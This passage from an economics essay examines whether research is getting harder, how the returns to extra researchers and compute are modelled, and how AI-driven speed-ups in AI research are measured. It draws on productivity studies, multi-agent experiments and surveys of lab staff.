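Philippon fits both models to TFP data from the end of the Second World War to 1983, then compares their forecasts up to 2019. Both fit the earlier data about equally well, but the exponential model, which assumes steady percentage growth, badly overestimates later TFP, while the additive model, which assumes growth by steady amounts, comes close. He repeats the exercise with rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries between 1890 and 2019. The additive model forecasts better in every country, and the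 exponential model's errors are 30% to 60% larger. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion with Bayesian methods, even when they initially assume that the additive model is unlikely.

Philippon finds that the annual gain in TFP, otherwise steady, jumped in Britain in the late 1600s and again around 1830, and in the United States around 1930, after factories and homes adopted electricity. Incomes keep rising even when TFP growth is additive. Higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, so output per hour rises by larger and larger amounts even as its growth rate falls toward zero.

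The two models differ in how much today's discoveries help with tomorrow's. If the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier, TFP would now be 58% higher under exponential growth, because everything discovered since would have built on a higher base. Under additive growth, the country would have kept the early gain, and TFP would be about 10% higher. Philippon finds the 58% figure implausible. Not every discovery helps with later ones. Microscopes help people find new drugs, for example, but those drugs don't help people build better microscopes.

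On this account, much of the famous productivity slowdown is a matter of units. US growth rates have fallen since the 1950s, but the annual gains have not. (The euro area's gains have fallen, from 0.037 a year before 1990 to 0.016 after, so the additive model doesn't explain away every slowdown.)

The additive model doesn't necessarily solve the puzzle that Bloom and colleagues raised, because the amount of research has grown, and Philippon doesn't conclude that ideas are no harder to find than they used to be. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) reports that American companies' R&D spending has tripled since the late 1970s. If annual gains in TFP stayed the same, each dollar of R&D now adds a third as much TFP as it did then, and a bit over a fifth as much in percentage terms. (Adjusting spending for wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, would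 make both declines smaller.) The choice of unit makes so little difference here because TFP rose by only about half over the period, whereas transistor counts rose more than a millionfold.

### Doubts about the data

Even in percentages, the 18-fold figure for chips is not solid. Guzey and colleagues reduce it in four steps:

1. Leave out companies' research on things other than semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues made this adjustment themselves, and it lowers the figure from 18 to 8.
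2. Assume that half of the remaining research is now for other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells. This leaves 4.
3. Assume that the best people moved to software, so that the typical chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas. This leaves 1.
4. Assume that large, aging companies make it twice as hard to get an idea into production. This leaves 0.5, and ideas have become easier to find.

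The critics don't believe the final figure and offer it only to show how many assumptions the original one contains. The first two steps seem reasonable. The third greatly affects the result but rests on thin evidence that people in the top 0.25% of mathematical ability at a young age go on to produce several times as many patents and papers as people slightly below them. Bloom and colleagues also have a partial answer to the third step, which is that less talented researchers earn less, so dividing spending by a standard wage already counts them as fewer researchers. Guzey and colleagues respond that nobody has checked whether pay follows talent this closely, and that in research it probably doesn't. But the reply's main question still seems a good one, which is whether as many researchers of equal quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. Hardly anyone, including the critics,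 would say yes.

TFP is a weaker measure than the transistor count. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that labor and capital don't explain. It therefore also reflects recessions, regulation and how efficiently companies use their resources. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. TFP also misses most of the value of free products. Wikipedia replaced encyclopedias that people paid for, which if anything lowers measured output.

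These are good reasons not to judge a decade of innovation, or a single country, by its TFP, but they are weaker reasons to dismiss a 41-fold decline. A constant undercount doesn't affect the trend. To remove the decline, TFP growth in the 2000s would have to understate innovation 41 times as badly as it did in the 1930s. The internet's free services could account for some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

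Fort and colleagues avoid the problem by separating two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. They use patents as a measure of ideas, and they follow American companies from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of R&D fell among publicly traded companies, which earlier studies had relied on, but rose across all companies combined. The link between R&D spending and patents also strengthened. The estimates imply that doubling a company's R&D went with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more in the 2010s, though these are correlations and the spending may not have caused the extra patents.

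Fort and colleagues partly allow for differences in patents' value by also counting "breakthrough" patents and citations from other companies, both of which rose relative to spending. They also find that companies whose stock of patents grows faster have faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link hasn't weakened. The growth that patents don't explain did decline. Their study is evidence against a shortage of ideas, but exponential growth would still be as hard to sustain as Bloom and colleagues say. One possible reason is that companies now benefit less from each other's ideas.

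### Asking scientists which discoveries matter

Another approach is to ask experts how important past discoveries were, rather than use growth statistics. For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. They scored each decade by how often its discoveries were chosen. Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged, above most of what followed. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries did about as well as earlier ones or slightly better. Because the number of scientists and their funding had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing much less relative to the money and people put into it.

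The judgments are at least about importance itself, but they have no natural unit. If every physicist considers one discovery more important than another, it wins 100% of the time, whether they think it is slightly more important or a thousand times more important. A win rate mostly measures how much the judges agree. One could convert win rates into a scale like chess Elo ratings, but the size of a step would still depend on how much physicists disagree.

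Using Nobel discoveries adds further biases. The prizes come once a year and at most three people can share one, so if physics began to produce twice as many great discoveries, many would go without a prize. The survey compares the best few results of each decade and can't show how many great discoveries there were. Old discoveries have also had longer to prove useful and enter the textbooks, and physicists may credit quantum mechanics with everything that people later built on it. Collison and Nielsen left out work since 1990 because the committee had honored so little of it. The survey also leaves out whole fields, including most of computer science, so it would miss progress in new fields that made up for the decline of old ones.

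### One equation for getting harder

Economists can express all these possibilities in one equation, which Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors, proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units, it is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of output so far, such as transistors per chip, TFP, or the algorithmic efficiency of AI training.
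- R is research input, such as the effective number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is the parallel labor exponent, which sets how much faster progress goes with more researchers at once. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they get in each other's way, it is below 1.
- β (beta) is the difficulty exponent, which sets how fast further percentage growth gets harder as A rises.

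Suppose the amount of research stays constant and A starts at 1, growing at first by 10% a year. The table shows how many years each doubling of A takes.

| β | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 23 | 187 | 1,493 |

If β is 0, the growth rate never falls, and the same number of researchers can double A every seven years forever. Paul Romer assumed this in his 1990 growth model. If β is 1, the growth rate halves whenever A doubles, so A rises by 0.1 every year, which is Philippon's additive growth. In general, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

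To estimate β from a period of steady growth, one can set λ to 1 and divide the growth rate of research by the growth rate of output. For Moore's law, research grew 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year, so β is about 0.19. This is close to the fifth root mentioned earlier because, when λ is 1, A^β is the unit in which every researcher has been equally productive throughout.

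The two answers about Moore's law are also consistent, because they define "harder" differently. Bloom and colleagues mean that percentage growth gets harder, which happens whenever β is above 0. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes a similar equation for the absolute increase in output and calls research harder only if that increase shrinks as output grows, which requires a β above 1 in the notation here. With a β of 0.19, chip research got harder by Bloom and colleagues' definition and easier by Jones's.

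The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research. For growth to stay steady, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so A rises in proportion to R^(λ/β). Each doubling of cumulative research therefore eventually brings r doublings of output. If λ is 1, r is about 5 for Moore's law. For the whole US economy, Epoch AI uses an r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues and finds about 0.25 in its own replication, so doubling all research eventually raises TFP by 19% to 25%. If λ is 1, an r of 0.32 implies a β of about 3, which means research on the economy as a whole has become harder in both senses. Epoch AI's estimates of r for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, the value above which AI that did all its own research could keep speeding itself up.

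Fort and colleagues have a reservation about β, which nobody observes directly. Economists choose the value that reconciles the growth of research with the growth of output. They can always find one, but it differs between industries and periods. If growth slowed because of regulation or weaker competition, economists using this method would still attribute the slowdown to ideas getting harder to find and would infer a higher β.

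## How output changes when more researchers work in parallel

The parallel labor exponent, λ, is as hard to observe as β. When a field's workforce and output both grow steadily, we can estimate only the ratio between the two exponents from the record. That ratio is enough to extend the trend, but AI could break the trend by multiplying the number of researchers within months. The initial speedup would then depend on λ alone. With 100 times as many researchers, progress would be 100 times as fast if λ is 1, 16 times as fast if it is 0.6, and 4 times as fast if it is 0.3.

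### Why extra researchers add less

When two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing, because anyone can use an idea without using it up. A second identical factory, by contrast, doubles the number of cars produced. Trammell (2026) starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

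Suppose there are 100 equally good ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. Ten researchers find 9.6 different ideas on average and 20 find 18.2, which is nearly twice as many. But 100 researchers find 63 and 200 find 87, an increase of only 37%. As the field gets more crowded, λ falls from 0.93 between 10 and 20 researchers to 0.45 between 100 and 200.

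AI agents may duplicate more work than people do, because copies of one model think alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game together. Eighteen of them each opened a separate line of work in the code and named it "mvp-game-loop". *Athanor* (2026), in which agents worked on improving already trained language models, reports that the agents' clearest limit was a lack of diversity in their ideas.

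Letting agents see each other's results doesn't necessarily help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialized roles wrote AI chip code that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from independent agents. Their code ran in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than code from agents that only shared results. These ranges imply that in at least one test, agents that only shared results wrote slower code than independent agents.

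Some steps also have to wait for others. If a project takes one researcher 100 weeks, and 10 of those weeks are experiments that must follow one another, then 10 researchers need at least 19 weeks, 100 need almost 11, and no number of researchers can finish in less than 10. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but as Trammell notes, shortening each experiment takes something like a faster chip.

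*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports on Google's tests of 180 arrangements of AI agents. Teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents could study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Kim and Liu attribute this to the effort the agents spent communicating.

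Anthropic saw similar costs when it gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. With older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the swarm grew, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, shared files and still merged most of its work. Coordination costs can evidently change a lot within a few model releases, so a λ measured on one generation of agents may not apply to the next.

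Finally, researchers share computing power. If a laboratory has ten times as many researchers but buys no more chips, each can run a tenth as many experiments.

### More, faster or better

Making researchers faster avoids some of these losses. Someone who thinks twice as fast learns from one step before starting the next and doesn't need to coordinate with a second person. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume λ is 0.6 and that progress rises with the square root of research labor when compute is fixed, as in Cotra's model.

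- Thirty times as many researchers make progress 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 2.8 times as fast.
- Thirty times faster thinking makes it 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast.

Together, 900 times as much labor makes progress about 15 times as fast. If the company had instead used 900 copies at normal speed, the same formula would give only 7.7. An estimate of AI labor in researcher-hours treats the two arrangements as equal. (Fast thinkers still have to wait for their experiments to finish, which this formula captures only roughly.)

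Making researchers more capable has a different effect from adding more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency to population growth, because they let the same chips run more automated researchers. Gains in capability raise the limit on what those researchers can achieve without increasing their number. In the paper's model, capability gains alone can't sustain exponential growth, because a fixed population eventually can't keep up the pace of progress as ideas get harder to find.

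### When only the best result counts

λ would depend on which results count even if researchers never duplicated work or waited for each other. If 1,000 teams each fix a different fault in a program, all the fixes are useful, but if each team designs its own version of the same component, the program can use only the best one. The table compares these two cases when each team completes one project.

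| Teams | Total value if every project counts (average = 1) | Best project if quality is normally distributed (standard deviations above average) | Best project if value has a Pareto tail with exponent 2 (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |

When every project counts, total value is proportional to the number of teams and λ is 1.

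If project results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, exceptional projects are so rare that going from 100 teams to 1,000 raises the expected best result by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. With an exponent of 2, the chance that a project is worth more than v is 1/v². Among N projects, about N/v² are worth more than v, and this number is one when v is √N. The best project's value therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of teams, so λ is 0.5. With an exponent of 3, it grows as the cube root. Having many people look for ideas helps more when the value of ideas is more unequal.

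In the normal case, λ depends on how much a standard deviation of quality is worth. Suppose each one multiplies a project's value by ten. Projects at the levels in the table are then worth about 35, 320 and 1,700 times as much as one of average quality, and λ between 10 and 100 teams is 0.97. Now suppose that, for the same teams and ideas, each standard deviation adds $1 million to an average value of $5 million. The best project is then worth $6.5 million with 10 teams and $7.5 million with 100, and λ is 0.06.

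Most research falls somewhere between the case where every result adds to the total and the case where only the best result counts. Suppose a model has 10 components that researchers can improve separately, the value of each attempt follows the Pareto distribution in the table, and only the best attempt at each component is kept. Ten teams, one per component, produce a total value of 20. A hundred teams, ten per component, produce 57, so λ is 0.45. If researchers could find 100 separate components to work on, the hundred teams would produce 200 and λ would be 1. λ therefore depends on how many separate problems a field has, as well as on how its researchers work.

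*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a group of four independent agents that had the same total budget. On average, the group scored 21% higher in a programming contest, wrote chip code that ran in 14% fewer cycles, and scored 10% higher on an algorithm problem. It did no better at improving the training of a small language model. Part of the group's advantage probably comes from choosing the best of several attempts. In the programming contest, the single agent's three runs varied widely around an average of 795,000 points, and the best reached 961,000, close to the group's average of 964,000. The experiment compares ways of dividing a fixed budget, so it doesn't show what happens when the budget grows.

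Short experiments can measure λ without settling the whole argument about units. They compare a small and a large workforce that start from the same point, and if both make small gains, changing the unit rescales both gains by about the same factor. In the NanoGPT speedrun, cutting the record time by 2% is about twice as good as cutting it by 1%, whether progress is measured in seconds or logarithms. The choice of unit matters only for large gains. Measured in seconds, cutting the time by 83% is about 8 times as good as cutting it by 10%, but measured in logarithms it is about 17 times as good. This method doesn't work for β, which compares progress at different levels.

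### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. People are slower but can reach every apple. An apple is an improvement that someone could make, such as a change that speeds up an algorithm. If the tree starts with one unit of apples, the amount left is:

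apples left = q × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − q) × e^(−r_H x_H)

- q is the share of apples that agents can reach. (Cunningham and Shetty call it λ, but it has nothing to do with the parallel labor exponent.)
- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find unpicked apples, per unit of spending.

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can pick.

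Suppose a tree has 100 apples and agents can reach only 20 of them. A person picks a fifth of the remaining apples each month, and an agent takes a month to pick every apple within its reach. After a month, one person has picked 20 apples, and so has one agent. Two people would pick 36 in that time, but two agents would still pick only 20. Two people therefore do better than two agents in any unit that preserves the order of outcomes, because 36 apples always rank above 20.

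In this example, an agent is worth one month of a person's work however long people have already worked on the tree, as long as no similar agent has worked on it. After a person has picked for a year, about 7 apples are left and the agent can reach only 1.4 of them, but a person would also pick just 1.4 in the next month. Once an agent has picked the low apples, a second, similar agent is worth nothing. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, which they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

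The one-time jump follows from the equation. People always pick the same proportion of the remaining apples, so the logarithm of the number left falls in a straight line over time. An agent that clears the low apples multiplies the remainder by 1 − q. This moves the line down without changing its slope, so progress then continues at the old pace. If the next generation of agents can reach 36% of the apples instead of 20%, it multiplies the remainder by 0.64 / 0.80, or 0.8, which is worth another month of a person's work. Most other models of AI research predict a lasting change of slope, because AI in those models either multiplies each researcher's output or adds workers who can do everything people can.

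However, if new models come out often enough, the jumps raise the average pace. Suppose that every three months a new model clears another fifth of the remaining apples. With one person working, every three months then bring four months of progress, so the average pace is a third higher for as long as the models keep improving. Partly for this reason, Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth.

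The equation also gives the best amount to spend on agents. One should use them until another dollar would find as many apples if spent on people, which happens at:

x_A = (1 / r_A) × ln[q(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − q) r_H)]

If agents can reach a fifth of the apples and find those ten times as cheaply as people do, spending on agents should stop once they have picked 56% of the apples they can reach. A larger budget doesn't change this stopping point, so all the extra money should go to people.

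#### How well do its assumptions hold?

Most of the evidence available in April suggested that AI's reach in research was limited. Karpathy let an AI agent work for about two days on his code for training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped solve just over 50 of Paul Erdős's problems and that about 600 remained unsolved.

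In November, as Williams reported, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody would have called a low apple. The model allows for this because a new generation of agents can reach higher, and because Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever is easy for the agent. But under that definition, anything an agent achieves was within its reach. The model's testable claim is that adding more copies of the same agent, or running it for longer, soon stops helping.

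Tan and colleagues tested something close to this. After agents in the programming contest had stopped making much progress, another 30 attempts each improved the best score by only 1.4% to 1.9%. The researchers then returned to the same point and erased the agents' memories and every earlier solution except the best. With the same number of attempts, a single agent gained 4.5%, and a team of four that could see each other's solutions gained 9.2%, for little more than half the money. The model was the same, so part of the barrier had been its accumulated history rather than its ability. Repeated resets brought smaller gains, though (11.2%, then 4.8%, then 1.7% in the main experiment), so there may still be a limit at a higher score.

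Anthropic found no sign of a limit when it set 45 Mythos Preview agents to search 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate. A second group of agents, working independently on assigned sections of code, found flaws at a similar cost where both groups searched, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The projects contain a lot of code, so the agents may not have run out of easy-to-find flaws yet.

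The most doubtful assumption is that discoveries never create new opportunities for improvement. A new training method often brings new settings to adjust, which agents do well. If every human discovery opens up a few more easy improvements, agents keep contributing in proportion to what people find, and the acceleration lasts. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this possibility but leave it out of their model, along with the compute that experiments need.

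### How large is λ?

Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. They use 0.6 and multiply it by 0.5 to allow for fixed compute. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%. They consider exponents from 0.15 to 0.6, which give increases of 11% to 52%.

This uncertainty gets much larger when one estimates labor from progress. Making discoveries three times as fast takes 9 times the labor in Cotra's square-root model, which has no separate allowance for duplicated work. With Davidson and Houlden's central exponent, it takes 39 times as many researchers, and their full range of exponents gives anywhere from 6 to about 1,500 times as many. Nobody can reliably use the pace of AI progress to estimate how much labor AI is adding without a better estimate of λ.

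Trammell objects to using a constant λ because it implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress 4,000 times as fast. But no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, since they would have to design, install and test each change before starting on the next. Trammell adds a ceiling, so that the research effort that counts is the smaller of the effort available and the most that current methods of dividing and recombining work can use. He calls these methods parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents as an example.

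What happens after AI takes over AI research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose each step of progress doubles the number of AI researchers and takes 1.5 times as much work as the step before. Suppose also that the first step takes 12 months and, for simplicity, that λ is 1 below the ceiling.

| Growth of the ceiling per step | Months for each step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress explodes, as in the usual models |
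| 1.8 times | 12, 10, 8.3, 6.9 | Progress explodes, but later |
| 1.5 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays at a steady exponential rate |

In the first row, the ceiling keeps up with the number of researchers, so it never matters. In the second, it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the difficulty of the work. In the third, it only keeps up with the difficulty, so the extra researchers have nothing useful to do.

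Past data can't show which row applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, so the ceiling would have had little visible effect. He expects that switching from people to AI could raise the ceiling sharply, but only once, because copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But he warns that the copies have the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

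He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period, to find how many can work together before extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating this with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit changes. The experiment would take few resources relative to the importance of the result.

### Can researchers replace compute?

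The factor of 0.5 for fixed compute is also an assumption. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that minimizes its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. The table shows how much research effort rises as the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed, if both inputs have equal weight at the start.

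| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort no matter how much labor is added. If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute well enough for research effort to keep growing almost in proportion to the workforce. Cotra's square root is the case where σ is 1.

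Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58, well above 1, when they measured compute in calculations. They got −0.10 when they measured it in experiments close to the size of the laboratory's largest models. (A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

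The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If computing becomes half as expensive but the largest models need ten times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs five times as much. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. When compute is measured in calculations, that share grew as the price fell, as one would expect if compute can replace researchers. When it is measured in frontier experiments, the share grew as the price rose, as one would expect if researchers can't do without compute.

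Neither estimate is solid. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute throughout, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is therefore the same for every company and year, and the estimate near zero depends only on changes in staff numbers. A different way of calculating compute prices also cuts the higher estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call that result similar, although it moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1.

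The better unit depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. The switch from LSTMs to transformers brought much larger gains at large scale than at small scale, which suggests that some experiments have to be big. An AI that got better at extrapolating from small runs would ease the compute bottleneck, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't account for that.

### One slow task

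Jones treats research as a long list of tasks rather than two inputs. A parameter θ sets how much the slowest tasks limit overall output. At his preferred value of −1, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and overall output is the harmonic mean of output on each task, an average that low values dominate.

If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. Researchers can now spend the whole budget on human tasks instead of two thirds of it, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. The machines' tasks also no longer slow progress, which gives another factor of 1.5.

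To go faster, AI has to take over tasks that people do now. If it is infinitely good at all of them, the limit on the speed-up is:

| Share of current human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

Jones takes his value of θ from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was about how the people in a team combine, so it may not describe how people combine with machines. He also argues, more intuitively, that computers do in a minute statistical calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

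In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones's formula is consistent with this, since each tenfold cut in the remaining human tasks raises the limit a hundredfold. Jones expects much larger gains in software and pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

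Jones's model also matters for benchmarks, which usually report a simple average over many tasks. If AI makes nine of ten equally important tasks 100 times as productive and leaves the tenth unchanged, the simple average rises 90-fold, while the harmonic mean rises 9-fold. He suggests choosing the average to suit the research. Experimenters could vary the effort spent on each task, measure the effect on the finished result, and estimate θ for that field directly.

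## Code volume, time saved and self-reported speed-ups inside AI companies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In March, its researchers estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. All three figures could be right because they measure different stages of research, from code to a researcher's output to a model's capability. Converting one into another requires assumptions about what share of the work AI speeds up and what the extra work is worth.

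### What the companies count

Anthropic counts only code that it has accepted into its codebase, a stricter test than whether the code works. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a well-known coding benchmark. Even so, Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

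Claude's share of the merged code, more than 80% by May, is harder to interpret. An 80% share means five times as much code if people still write as much as they used to, but no extra code if Claude only writes what people would otherwise have typed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

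OpenAI's activity figures have grown even faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up elevenfold, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These figures all measure inputs, so an agent that works all night on an approach that fails adds as much to them as one that finds a better way to train a model.

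In a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was about four times as much output with the Mythos Preview model as with no AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the gain were literally fourfold, the company would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour instead.

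That is hard to reconcile with the April system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic put the AI-driven speed-up of its overall progress "well short of" a factor of two. Limited compute explains part of the gap. In a rough model by Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of progress rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed, so researchers working four times as fast would make progress 2.1 times as fast, which is still more than Anthropic's estimate.

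### How much of the work is coding?

Suppose a research project takes 40 hours, half of it coding and half of it reading, planning experiments and discussing results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 2.5 hours instead of 20, and the project takes 22.5 hours instead of 40. It goes 1.8 times as fast, not eight times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / g)

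Here s is the share of the time that coding took before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become.

| Share of the work that is coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 10 |

As Cunningham (2026) notes in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, it is easy to use the wrong share. After AI, coding takes 2.5 of the project's 22.5 hours, or 11%. Putting 11% into the formula would wrongly give a speed-up of 1.1. With the later share, the right calculation is an ordinary weighted average (0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 8), which gives 1.8 again.

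Faster coding can also add to the rest of the work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code. If review grows by five hours, the project takes 27.5 hours and the speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.5.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

People do more of a task when it takes less time, but Amdahl's law assumes that they keep doing the same work. METR (2026) analyzed this in a May note, using the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half changing code. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, so the engineer goes from 0.8 changes a day to 4.

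| Day's work | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix: 4 documents, 0.8 code changes | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| New mix: 4 documents, 4 code changes | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3 |

An engineer who says that today's work would have taken three days without AI is right, but that figure overstates the gain in value, because without AI nobody would have spent 20 hours on those four code changes. Measuring the speed-up on the old mix of work understates the gain, because it leaves out the benefit of shifting toward work that AI has made faster. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, as METR assumes for illustration, the engineer produces 2.2 times as much value with AI.

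*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics behind this ordering, which economists know from the theory of price indices. The ordering holds for people who choose their tasks to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each, though real people may do neither.

Estimates of time saved can greatly overstate the value of AI's work. METR staff call something a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it easy. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that would not have been done without Claude. They were therefore presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, but a calculation of time saved would include all four years.

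#### Asking about value instead

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value they produced. The median reported speed gain was 3 times. For value, METR asked how long they would have taken to deliver the same value without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

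The gap between speed and value is in the direction the engineer's example predicts, though METR had expected it to be larger. The gap also suggests a problem with Anthropic's poll, which asked about projects that people would have worked on regardless. That question should give a cautious figure, but METR guesses that many respondents thought of the tasks they do now instead.

METR's own figures may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR's staff, who know the research on how badly people judge their own productivity, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

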